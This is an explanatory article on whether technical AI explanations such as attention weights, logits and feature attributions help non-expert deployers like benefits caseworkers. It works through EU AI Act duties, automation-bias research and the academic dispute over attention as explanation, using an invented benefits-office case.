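# Do technical explanations such as attention weights and logits serve non-expert deployers, and how can an assessor test them?

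## What an AI system can show about its workings, and who has to use it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people how an AI system arrived at an output. Most current systems learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To turn an application form into a recommendation, such a system calculates with a very large set of learned numbers, which nobody can read as reasons. An explanation method extracts information from that calculation, or probes the system from outside, and presents the result in a form people can see, such as a percentage or a shaded passage of text.

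Engineers have been the main users of these methods. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). They found that explanations of single predictions mostly went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to check and debug models before release. Domain experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, were the second most common users. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI, so the findings may not hold for every industry.

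### The people around a system

The EU's AI Act defines two of the main parties. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Both terms remain in the consolidated text of July 2026, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces.

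The deployer in law is often an organisation, but the person reading the screen is a member of staff, usually someone who knows the work well and has no technical training. The affected person is the one that member of staff makes a decision about, such as an applicant for a loan or a benefit. The assessor is whoever judges whether the explanation is good enough. The Act has no single role of that name, and the job may fall to an internal reviewer, an outside auditor, a certification body or a national authority.

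### A case from a benefits office

In an invented example, a town benefits office receives applications that each consist of a letter and a set of form fields. A small transformer classifier reads both and advises "pay" or "refer for a check". A classifier is a program that sorts its input into a fixed set of answers. A transformer is a kind of neural network, common in language software, in which each piece of a text can draw information from the other pieces. The software company that built the tool is the provider, and the town is the deployer. A caseworker reads the advice and decides, and the town's internal auditor is the assessor.

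For one applicant the model produces two raw numbers, 2.0 for refer and 1.2 for pay, which the software converts and displays as "refer, 69%". The office refers every application that scores 30% or above for "refer", a threshold it chose itself rather than one the model learned. A caseworker could easily miss that an applicant at 35% is therefore also sent for a check, although the model gives "pay" a higher probability.

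Amsterdam tried a tool called Smart Check, which used 15 data points to label benefit applications as worth investigating or not, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. An enforcement officer then checked whether the label was justified. If it was, a colleague investigated. Another employee made the final decision.

### Six things the tool could show

The provider could put any of six kinds of information in front of the caseworker.

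| Explanation mechanism | What it is | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | A number between 0 and 1 for how much one part of a transformer draws on a given position in the input. | The words of the letter, shaded by weight, with "rent" the darkest |
| Logit | The raw number a model gives each possible answer before the numbers become probabilities. | 2.0 for refer, 1.2 for pay |
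| Confidence indicator | Any sign to the user of how likely an output is to be right: a percentage, a colour band or a phrase. | "Refer, 69%" |
| Feature attribution | A method that splits the model's output into contributions from the separate inputs. SHAP and LIME are the best known. | The rent field pushes the score up; a long stay at one address pushes it down |
| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of a change to the input that would have changed the result. | "Had the letter and the form given the same rent, the score would have been under 30%" |
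| Written reasons | Sentences that state why the system gave its output. | "Referred because the letter and the form give different rents" |

The model already computes attention weights and logits to produce its output, and the percentage is calculated directly from the logits. Attributions and counterfactuals take extra computation. The benefits classifier cannot write prose, so the provider would have to add fixed sentence templates or a second model that generates language to give written reasons. Anyone who can resubmit a changed form can test a counterfactual, but an assessor needs access to the model's internals to see attention weights.

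### Why an engineer and a caseworker need different explanations

An engineer uses the benefits tool's attribution list to improve the model. If the applicant's postcode ranks high across ten thousand applications, the engineer can drop that field or retrain the model. One data scientist interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues wondered whether 5 features might work as well as 60. The caseworker can't change the model and has a single application to handle, which they can pay, refer, hold while they ask for a document, or hand to a colleague. An explanation is actionable if the caseworker can use it to choose correctly among these options.

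Developers and operators also differ in what they know. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) rate developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field where the system is used. They rate operators, such as doctors and bankers who make decisions using a model's output, the other way round. Auditors have a moderate amount of both kinds of knowledge, and patients and customers have little of either. Dhar and colleagues therefore match feature attributions to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to operators, auditors and affected people. They base this matching on their reading of the literature, not on a trial with users. It is consistent with a comment from one of the eight experts Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed about the AI Act for *From Regulation to Interaction*, who called SHAP, a feature attribution method, too technical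 for most end users.

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether engineers can translate technical explanations for non-experts. They studied 194 graduate students, most of whom had already worked or interned in data science or software. Each student wrote explanations for a device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The researchers judged that 88% of the first-round explanations for patients would require machine-learning expertise to understand. Nearly all of these marked regions of the image, often without explaining what the marks meant, and one student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a bare array of numbers. In a second round, the course graded students against a written policy that required plain language, but the share needing expertise was still 86%.

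The researchers judged the students' work themselves, and the students had no clinicians to consult, so a product team might do better. Some students still wrote good handouts. One named the condition, explained in a sentence what it does to the eye, and told the patient to see a specialist urgently. The medical professionals Nahar and colleagues spoke to wanted even less detail than the good handouts contained.

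The benefits caseworker has four questions:

- Can I trust this one?
- What would change it?
- What do I tell the applicant?
- When should we stop using the tool?

A good average record does not tell a caseworker whether to trust the system's result for a single application. The caseworker also needs to know what would change the result, because two different rents may be a typing error that a phone call would clear up. The outcome changes only if the score falls below 30%, and a caseworker who assumes the threshold is 50% will give the applicant bad advice.

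Explaining a decision to an applicant requires information that no model contains. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), which examines CalFresh, California's food-benefit programme, warns that explanations to applicants may look plausible but omit the required legal authority or misstate the conditions for a benefit. Shading words in a letter to show their attention weights does not provide a legal ground for the decision. The applicant may also need to know whom to ask for a human review. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, treats this as a separate type of explanation from the reasons for the decision.

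An explanation of one case cannot establish when the office should stop using the tool. For that, the office needs a record of many cases and their outcomes, and someone with the authority to switch the tool off. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of a fraud-detection model in a major Dutch city, therefore recommends making the whole decision-making system explainable, including the institution around the model.

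### Four conditions for a useful explanation

An explanation serves a deployer when it reaches the deployer's screen, it describes the model accurately, the deployer understands it correctly, and it improves the decision. The first three conditions follow *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST. The report treats delivery, accuracy and understandability as separate properties, so a system can have one without the others. Phillips and colleagues add that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough, which is relevant to the caseworker's question about stopping. They state that their principles do not cover how people use a system once it is in service, so the fourth condition addresses that use.

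**Reaching the screen.** Suppose the benefits tool produces an accurate list of factors, and caseworkers in a trial understood the list and made better decisions with it. If the provider then ships a version that writes the list to a log file only engineers can open, caseworkers will never see the explanation, even though it is still sound.

An office may also withhold information on purpose. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 record from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request for an advance benefit payment is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who receives no risk rating and is not told that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, and says the aim is to protect against human bias. An employee who does not know about the model cannot defer to it,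 but also cannot explain its role to the claimant.

**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. An explanation can be clear and useful without being faithful. For example, a caseworker's screen might read "referred because the letter and the form give different rents" when the model had in fact reacted to the letterhead of a debt-advice charity. The caseworker understands the explanation and rings the applicant to settle the rent. Because rent errors are common, this habit catches real mistakes and improves the office's decisions. But the applicant has heard a wrong reason, and the office has no sign that its tool sends the charity's clients to checks.

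Phillips and colleagues point out that a system may reach a correct decision and still give an inaccurate account of how it got there, so faithfulness is separate from whether the advice was right. Stability, a related property, is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under small, irrelevant changes or repeated runs. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in the letter and the score stays at 69% but the top reason moves from rent to address, the caseworker has grounds to doubt both reasons. Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a fixed template will produce the same false reason every time.

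An explanation can be accurate and useful but still be misunderstood. The caseworker sees "refer, 69%" and takes it to mean that the applicant is probably lying. The number concerns the need for a check, and an honest applicant with muddled paperwork may well need one. The figure is the model's real output, and it may even improve the decision by making the caseworker look harder at a file that deserved it. The misreading does harm later, when the caseworker interviews the applicant.

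**Improving the decision.** *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is one cause of overreliance. The ICO also warns of the opposite tendency, which it calls automation-distrust bias. Counting how often a caseworker agrees with the tool will not reveal either problem. If the benefits tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the caseworker accepts all 100, the caseworker has overrelied in the ten cases where human judgement could have helped.

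A caseworker can read an accurate explanation, understand it, and still decide those ten cases the same way. For example, the caseworker learns that the rent field drove the score and refers the file as before. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that gave people AI advice with or without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not measurably help people reject wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

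Amsterdam had a broader version of the problem with Smart Check, a tool for flagging welfare applications for investigation. It used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to let people see how it produces its predictions, and the city prepared training and work instructions against automation bias. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share of justified ones. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that in a 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, the tool flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. It also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city ended the pilot in November 2023.

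The pilot did not isolate the effect of the explanations, so it cannot show that they failed. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points instead to the threshold for flagging applicants, a risk score above 0.56, which was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the model's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of people.

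## Listing what a deployer must be able to do

To test an explanation, an assessor first needs a list of what the caseworker must be able to do with the tool's output. The word "transparent" is too vague to test against. The EU's AI Act is a useful source for this list, because several of its provisions describe what people must be able to do as well as what the software must contain.

Those provisions apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are products, or safety components of products, that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. Others serve one of the purposes in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so the benefits office's tool most likely counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts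 some Annex III systems, including those that only prepare a human decision, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. A tool that scores applicants on their personal circumstances almost certainly profiles them.

### What the provider must supply

Article 13(1), as given on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. It makes no exception for models that are hard to explain and prescribes no method. The article mentions neither attention weights nor feature attributions, so the provider can choose a mechanism, and the assessor has to judge that choice by what deployers can do with it.

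Article 13(2) concerns the instructions for use, in effect the manual. They must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and also relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Article 13(3) lists what the manual must contain, and three of the items concern explanation:

- **13(3)(b)(iv):** where applicable, the system's technical capabilities to provide information that helps explain its output
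- **13(3)(b)(vii):** where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately
- **13(3)(d):** the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs

The Act does not define "where applicable". Moreira, Freitas and Novais ask in *Towards transparent AI* whether it means "when technically possible" or "when the field of use or a specific law requires it". A narrower reading is that the phrase covers only systems that already have an explanation function. Suppose the benefits tool shows only "refer, 69%". Its provider can leave item (iv) blank on the narrow reading, but not on the "technically possible" reading, because an engineer can compute feature attributions for almost any classifier.

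Under all of these readings, the provider must still comply with Article 13(1) and item (d), because neither contains the qualifier. An assessor who finds item (iv) blank should therefore ask what the provider relies on instead to make the output interpretable. For a bare percentage, this would have to include at least a page on what the number estimates and how often the tool is right at that level. Someone at the town has to add the 30% threshold to that page, because the office chose it itself.

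"Comprehensible to deployers" leaves a different gap, because it doesn't specify who within the deployer must understand the information. The legal deployer is the town, and its IT manager may understand a manual that the caseworker can't. The article also sets no reading level or test. Moreira and colleagues conclude that the information has to fit its audience, and favour a short, simple explanation first, with expert detail on request. A provider's promise to use plain language is weak evidence that its manual is plain. When Nahar and colleagues graded students against a plain-language policy, the share of explanations that required expertise barely moved. The assessor needs to name a reader before judging the manual, and can take one from Article 14, which refers to the people who carry out the oversight.

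Moreira and colleagues point out that the provider writes the instructions before anyone uses the system, so the instructions need not explain how the inputs affected a particular decision. A caseworker could understand every page of a good manual and still not know why this applicant scored 69%.

### What the person overseeing the system must be able to do

Article 14 comes closest to a list of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can perform these tasks "as appropriate and proportionate".

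Article 14(4)(a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies. At the benefits office, this means knowing which applications the tool handles badly and noticing strange patterns, such as a run of referrals that all involve letters from the same debt-advice charity. The caseworker therefore needs a statement of the tool's known weaknesses and a way to view many cases together.

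Under Article 14(4)(c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. The word "correctly" makes this testable because it implies a right answer. An assessor can show a caseworker "refer, 35%" and ask what it means. The right answer is that the model gave "pay" the higher probability and the office's own threshold triggered the referral. If caseworkers answer that the applicant is probably lying, the provider has not met the duty, even if the manual is good.

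Article 14(4)(d) covers the decision to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all. The better task to list here is overriding the advice when it is wrong and following it when it is right. An explanation that helps the caseworker do this is actionable. Read literally, Article 14(4)(d) requires only that the caseworker has the power to make the decision. But Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and under Article 14(2) the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks. A caseworker who overrides at random has the power but doesn't reduce any risk.

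### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) is weaker than the provisions around it because it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, not that they stop relying too much on the output. A caseworker who has read a warning about automation bias and can repeat it would satisfy the literal wording, even if ten of a hundred recommendations were wrong and the caseworker accepted all ten.

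Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as only a duty to give notice. They argue for a stricter reading, in which a provider must find out whether its measures against the bias work, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. On that reading, biased decisions can count as evidence that the provider failed.

The main difficulty with the stricter reading, as Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge, is proving bias, because one bad decision seldom shows it. Psychologists establish bias over many decisions, usually in an experiment, and they need to know which decisions were right. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, the provider sets a fairness floor that requires the selection rate for a minority group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If three of ten women and four of ten men get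 interviews, the ratio is 75%, which is below the floor. The employer may still consider the process fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, not the provider's percentage. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can tell whether the overseer deferred too much to the system.

The benefits office is better placed to spot wrong advice, but only when the advice is to refer an application, because a completed check shows whether the referral was justified. Nobody checks the applications the office paid without a referral, so it won't find wrong "pay" advice unless it also investigates a random sample of them.

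Laux and Ruschemeier currently regard expert testimony as the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal dispute. An expert could examine what the overseers knew about the bias, or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. An assessor who works before a dispute has an easier job, because the office can still run a test on cases with known answers.

The strict reading may also lead overseers to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a provider worried about Article 14(4)(b) may design its system to encourage doubt, for example by telling overseers that an output could be unreliable. Wrongly rejected advice can harm the deployer and the affected people, so the assessor should count it as well as wrongly accepted advice.

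Staff training does not guarantee these abilities either. Article 4 of the Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), replaced this with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, and added that no one has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. A certificate of attendance is therefore enough to show that a deployer took a measure, but it is weak evidence that the caseworker can resist a wrong recommendation.

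### The deployer's own duties

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act gives only the provider an explicit duty concerning automation bias, though many of its causes lie with the deployer: workload, training, accountability for results and the social environment at work. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but it cannot stop a town from giving caseworkers four minutes per file.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties, including the duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer must read this duty together with Article 14, and so must also address automation bias to the extent that it controls the causes. Authority is a separate issue from explanation. If a caseworker can refer an applicant with one click but needs a manager's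 signature to pay against the tool's advice, the office has made it easier to agree with the tool than to override it, and a better explanation will not change that.

Four other duties in Article 26 bear on explanations. The deployer must follow the instructions for use (26(1)), which assumes that staff understand them. It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use (26(5)). It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months (26(6)). When an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that they are subject to the system (26(11)).

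The logs are worth checking early because they may record the score and the time but not the explanation shown on the screen. If so, nobody can later establish what the caseworker saw, and the office cannot investigate a complaint that a false reason misled its staff.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions hides its fraud model from the employees who check high-risk requests. An EU deployer that did the same could hardly comply with Article 14(4) if those employees were also its overseers, so it would have to assign oversight to someone who sees the model's score.

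### What the applicant can ask for

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, an affected person has the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on output from an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

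Both concern the decision, which the model did not make. A list of feature attributions describes how the model reached 69%. It leaves out that any score over 30% leads to a check, that a caseworker then reviewed the file, and which rule on rent the office applied. The caseworker must be able to explain these points to the applicant. It is less clear whether a referral alone triggers the right. A refusal of benefits plainly has legal effects. A check that delays payment by six weeks might count as similarly significant for someone who cannot pay the rent, but the article does not settle this.

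How much detail the applicant should get is also an open question. Moreira and colleagues think a layperson must be able to follow the explanation, and that it should identify the elements of the decision without necessarily giving their exact values. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. BEUC's test is more useful to an assessor because an explanation can fail it. For example, an applicant who reads only that "your rent details influenced the outcome" cannot tell what to dispute, while one who reads that the letter gave a rent of 640 euros and the form gave 460 can send in the lease.

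The provider may not have equipped the town for this. Article 13(1) ties the required transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. That section includes Article 26, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. A provider could therefore argue that it owes the town enough information to run and oversee the tool, but nothing specifically for letters to applicants. A careful town would write the information it needs for those letters into the contract.

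### Why a formula is not an explanation

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 therefore remains secondary to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them.

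The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the company had reached its result. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this duty. The Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrets must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

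If a formula is not enough, neither is a table of logits or attention weights in a letter to an applicant. The ruling covers affected people, not caseworkers, and it concerns decisions a machine makes alone. The town could reply that its caseworkers decide, but the strength of that reply depends on what they do in practice. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation therefore weakens the town's position.

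### When the duties start

Most of these duties do not bind anyone yet. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86. However, the Commission may limit Articles 13 and 14 for Annex I products where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. It must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 13, 14 and 26, which could clarify the phrase "where applicable".

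The Act applies to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The town could therefore run its present tool unchanged until then without Articles 13 and 14 applying to it.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. A manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains the article, so formally it already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed Article 6, which defines them, to December 2027. The rule on older systems is a second obstacle, because it exempts their deployers from the whole Act, not only from the postponed chapters. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably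 face both objections, so the GDPR right is the safer basis for a request where a machine effectively took the decision.

### Who checks, and against what

Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. For systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include benefits tools, the provider uses internal control, without a notified body (an independent organisation officially authorised to certify). Biometric systems, under point 1, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. AI in Annex I products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and the amendment clarifies that including AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to bring in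 a third party. The Commission may later extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III systems.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this assessment covers only the section containing Articles 13 and 14. The town's auditor therefore has to check whether caseworkers have time and authority (Article 26) and whether applicants understand their letters (Article 86). The same copy defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance with that section or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If a provider replaces the percentage with reasons from a language model after the sale, that may well be a substantial modification.

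Providers would normally assess themselves against harmonised standards. These are technical documents, and providers who follow them are presumed to comply once the EU has published the standards' references. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

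Two of the drafts concern explanations. prEN 18229-2 covers transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes it as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market. prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight and has reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page.

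DIN's public table of contents lists clause 5.5.1 on awareness of automation bias, 5.5.2 on testing for it, 5.6.1 on support for interpreting outputs, and 5.6.2 on training material. Testing for automation bias goes further than the awareness in Article 14(4)(b). The first three clauses begin on the same page, so the one on testing is less than a page long. Until the final text is published, an assessor can cite the testing clause as a sign that testing belongs in the assessment, but not as a method.

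### Comparable rules outside the EU

In the UK, guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute divides explanations into six types, including the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it and what data went into it. The guidance is not a statutory code, and the ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions. Under the new rules, an organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must inform the person affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention.

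US lenders have a more specific duty under Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons on request, and may not simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short, so a lawful notice can still leave the applicant unsure what to change.

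US medical law comes closest to a test of the professional user. Software that supports clinical decisions can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Congress wrote that condition into the statute, so it still applies even though the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance in January 2026.

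### The duties as tasks for the benefits office

The table turns the EU duties into tasks the town's auditor can test. Some entries go beyond the wording of the Act. For Article 14(4)(b) in particular, the auditor tests what caseworkers do with wrong advice, as Laux and Ruschemeier's stricter reading requires, rather than whether they can describe automation bias. Documents can supply some of the evidence, but most of it has to come from watching people use the tool.

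| Duty | The caseworker's task | Evidence that the caseworker can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the output: Articles 13(1), 13(3)(b)(vii), 13(3)(d) and 14(4)(c) | Explain what "refer, 69%" and "refer, 35%" mean, and why both lead to a check | Caseworkers with only the office's normal training answer correctly on screens they have not seen before |
| Understand the instructions: Articles 13(2) and 13(3)(b)(iv) | Find out what the list of reasons covers and what it leaves out | Caseworkers find the passage and restate it without help from the provider |
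| Know the limits and spot anomalies: Article 14(4)(a) | Recognise applications the tool handles badly and report odd patterns | Caseworkers pick out faulty outputs that the auditor has mixed in with ordinary ones |
| Remain aware of automation bias: Article 14(4)(b) | Keep examining files after a long run of good advice | On cases with known answers, caseworkers reject wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice |
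| Disregard or override: Article 14(4)(d) | Pay, or hold the file for a document, when the referral is wrong | Caseworkers override the right test cases, and doing so takes no more approvals than agreeing |
| Competence, authority and support: Article 26(2) | Do all of this with a normal caseload | Results hold at the office's usual pace, and written rules give the caseworker the final decision |
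| Monitor, suspend and keep logs: Articles 26(5) and 26(6) | Report a suspected fault to someone who can switch the tool off | Logs link the score, the explanation on screen, the decision and the outcome; a named manager has the power to suspend |
| Inform the applicant: Article 26(11) | Tell the applicant that the office uses an AI system | A sample of letters contains the notice in plain words |
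| Explain the decision: Article 86 | State the tool's role, the facts that mattered and the legal ground | Readers without training can say, from the letter alone, what the tool did, why the office decided as it did and what they could dispute |

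## Judging attention weights

A provider that wants caseworkers to understand "refer, 69%" may start with attention weights, usually displayed as a heatmap that shades each word of the applicant's letter by its weight. The way attention works does not justify treating the darkest word as the reason for the referral, but a caseworker will tend to read it that way.

### How attention works

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. An attention step updates a token's vector with information from other tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the formula:

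Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V stand for queries, keys and values, and the model computes one of each for every token. In a rough analogy with a library search, the query is the search request, the key is a catalogue entry, and the value is the book's content.

To update a token, the model multiplies the token's query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per key. It divides each score by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key, so that longer vectors don't inflate the scores. Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

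Suppose the benefits tool compares one query with three words from a letter, "rent", "late" and "paid", and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. In this example each value is a single number, though real values are long vectors.

| Word | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Alternative weight | Alternative weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rent | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
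| late | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| paid | 0 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| Output | | | | 0.64 | | 0.64 |

On a heatmap, "rent" would be by far the darkest word, yet it contributes nothing to the output because its value is 0. The alternative weights give the same output but a quite different heatmap, with "rent" blank and "paid" the darkest, even though "paid" pulls the output down.

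"Rent" still affects the output. If someone deletes it, softmax divides all the weight between "late" and "paid", and the output rises to about 1.92. A word can matter because it supplies information or because it takes weight away from other words, and the shading looks the same in both cases.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers often presented attention heatmaps as explanations until Jain and Wallace tested the practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). By explanation they meant a faithful one, and they reasoned that if attention is faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

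They mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that processes a text one word at a time. For each text, they compared the attention weights with how sensitive the prediction was to each word (its gradient) and with how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. On their scale, 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For film reviews, the weights' agreement was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving words out. For posts about baseball and hockey, agreement with gradients was only about 0.1. In a simpler model that did not mix information between words before the attention step, agreement with gradients was around 0.65 on both tasks.

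Jain and Wallace then kept the trained models fixed and changed the weights. The original heatmap for one negative film review highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention off them did change a positive prediction.

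Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are also an imperfect measure of importance, and irrelevant words may have lowered the correlations. But on all but one dataset, gradients agreed with the results of leaving words out better than attention did, so noise alone is unlikely to explain attention's low correlations.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of how earlier parts of the model had changed the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's classification changed.

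Some of the tested models assign attention weights to whole sentences. In about 8% to 12% of texts, erasing the sentence with the most weight changed the model's decision while erasing a random other sentence did not. The reverse happened in only 1% to 3% of texts, so a high weight is somewhat informative. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision, perhaps because several sentences supported the same one.

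Serrano and Smith also erased items one at a time, in order of attention weight, until the model's decision changed. For ten of the 16 models that mixed context into each word or sentence, erasing items in order of gradient instead changed the decision with fewer erasures in more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and does not justify a decision.

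Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the model that computes weights, so no trained model had produced the resulting heatmaps. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to one score, so many combinations of weights are bound to give the same answer.

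Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They gave every word equal weight and compared F1 scores, which measure classification quality from 0 to 1. On one news task the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights there could prove little. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. One copy scored 0.905 on film reviews, about the same as the original's 0.902, although its weights were nearly as different from the original's as the measure allows. This confirmed that a properly trained model can produce a different heatmap for similar predictions, even if such heatmaps are harder to find than Jain and Wallace's method suggested.

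The copies failed another test, in which a simple network judged each word without its context and combined the results using weights supplied to it. On film reviews, the network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with the copy's. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter for the task.

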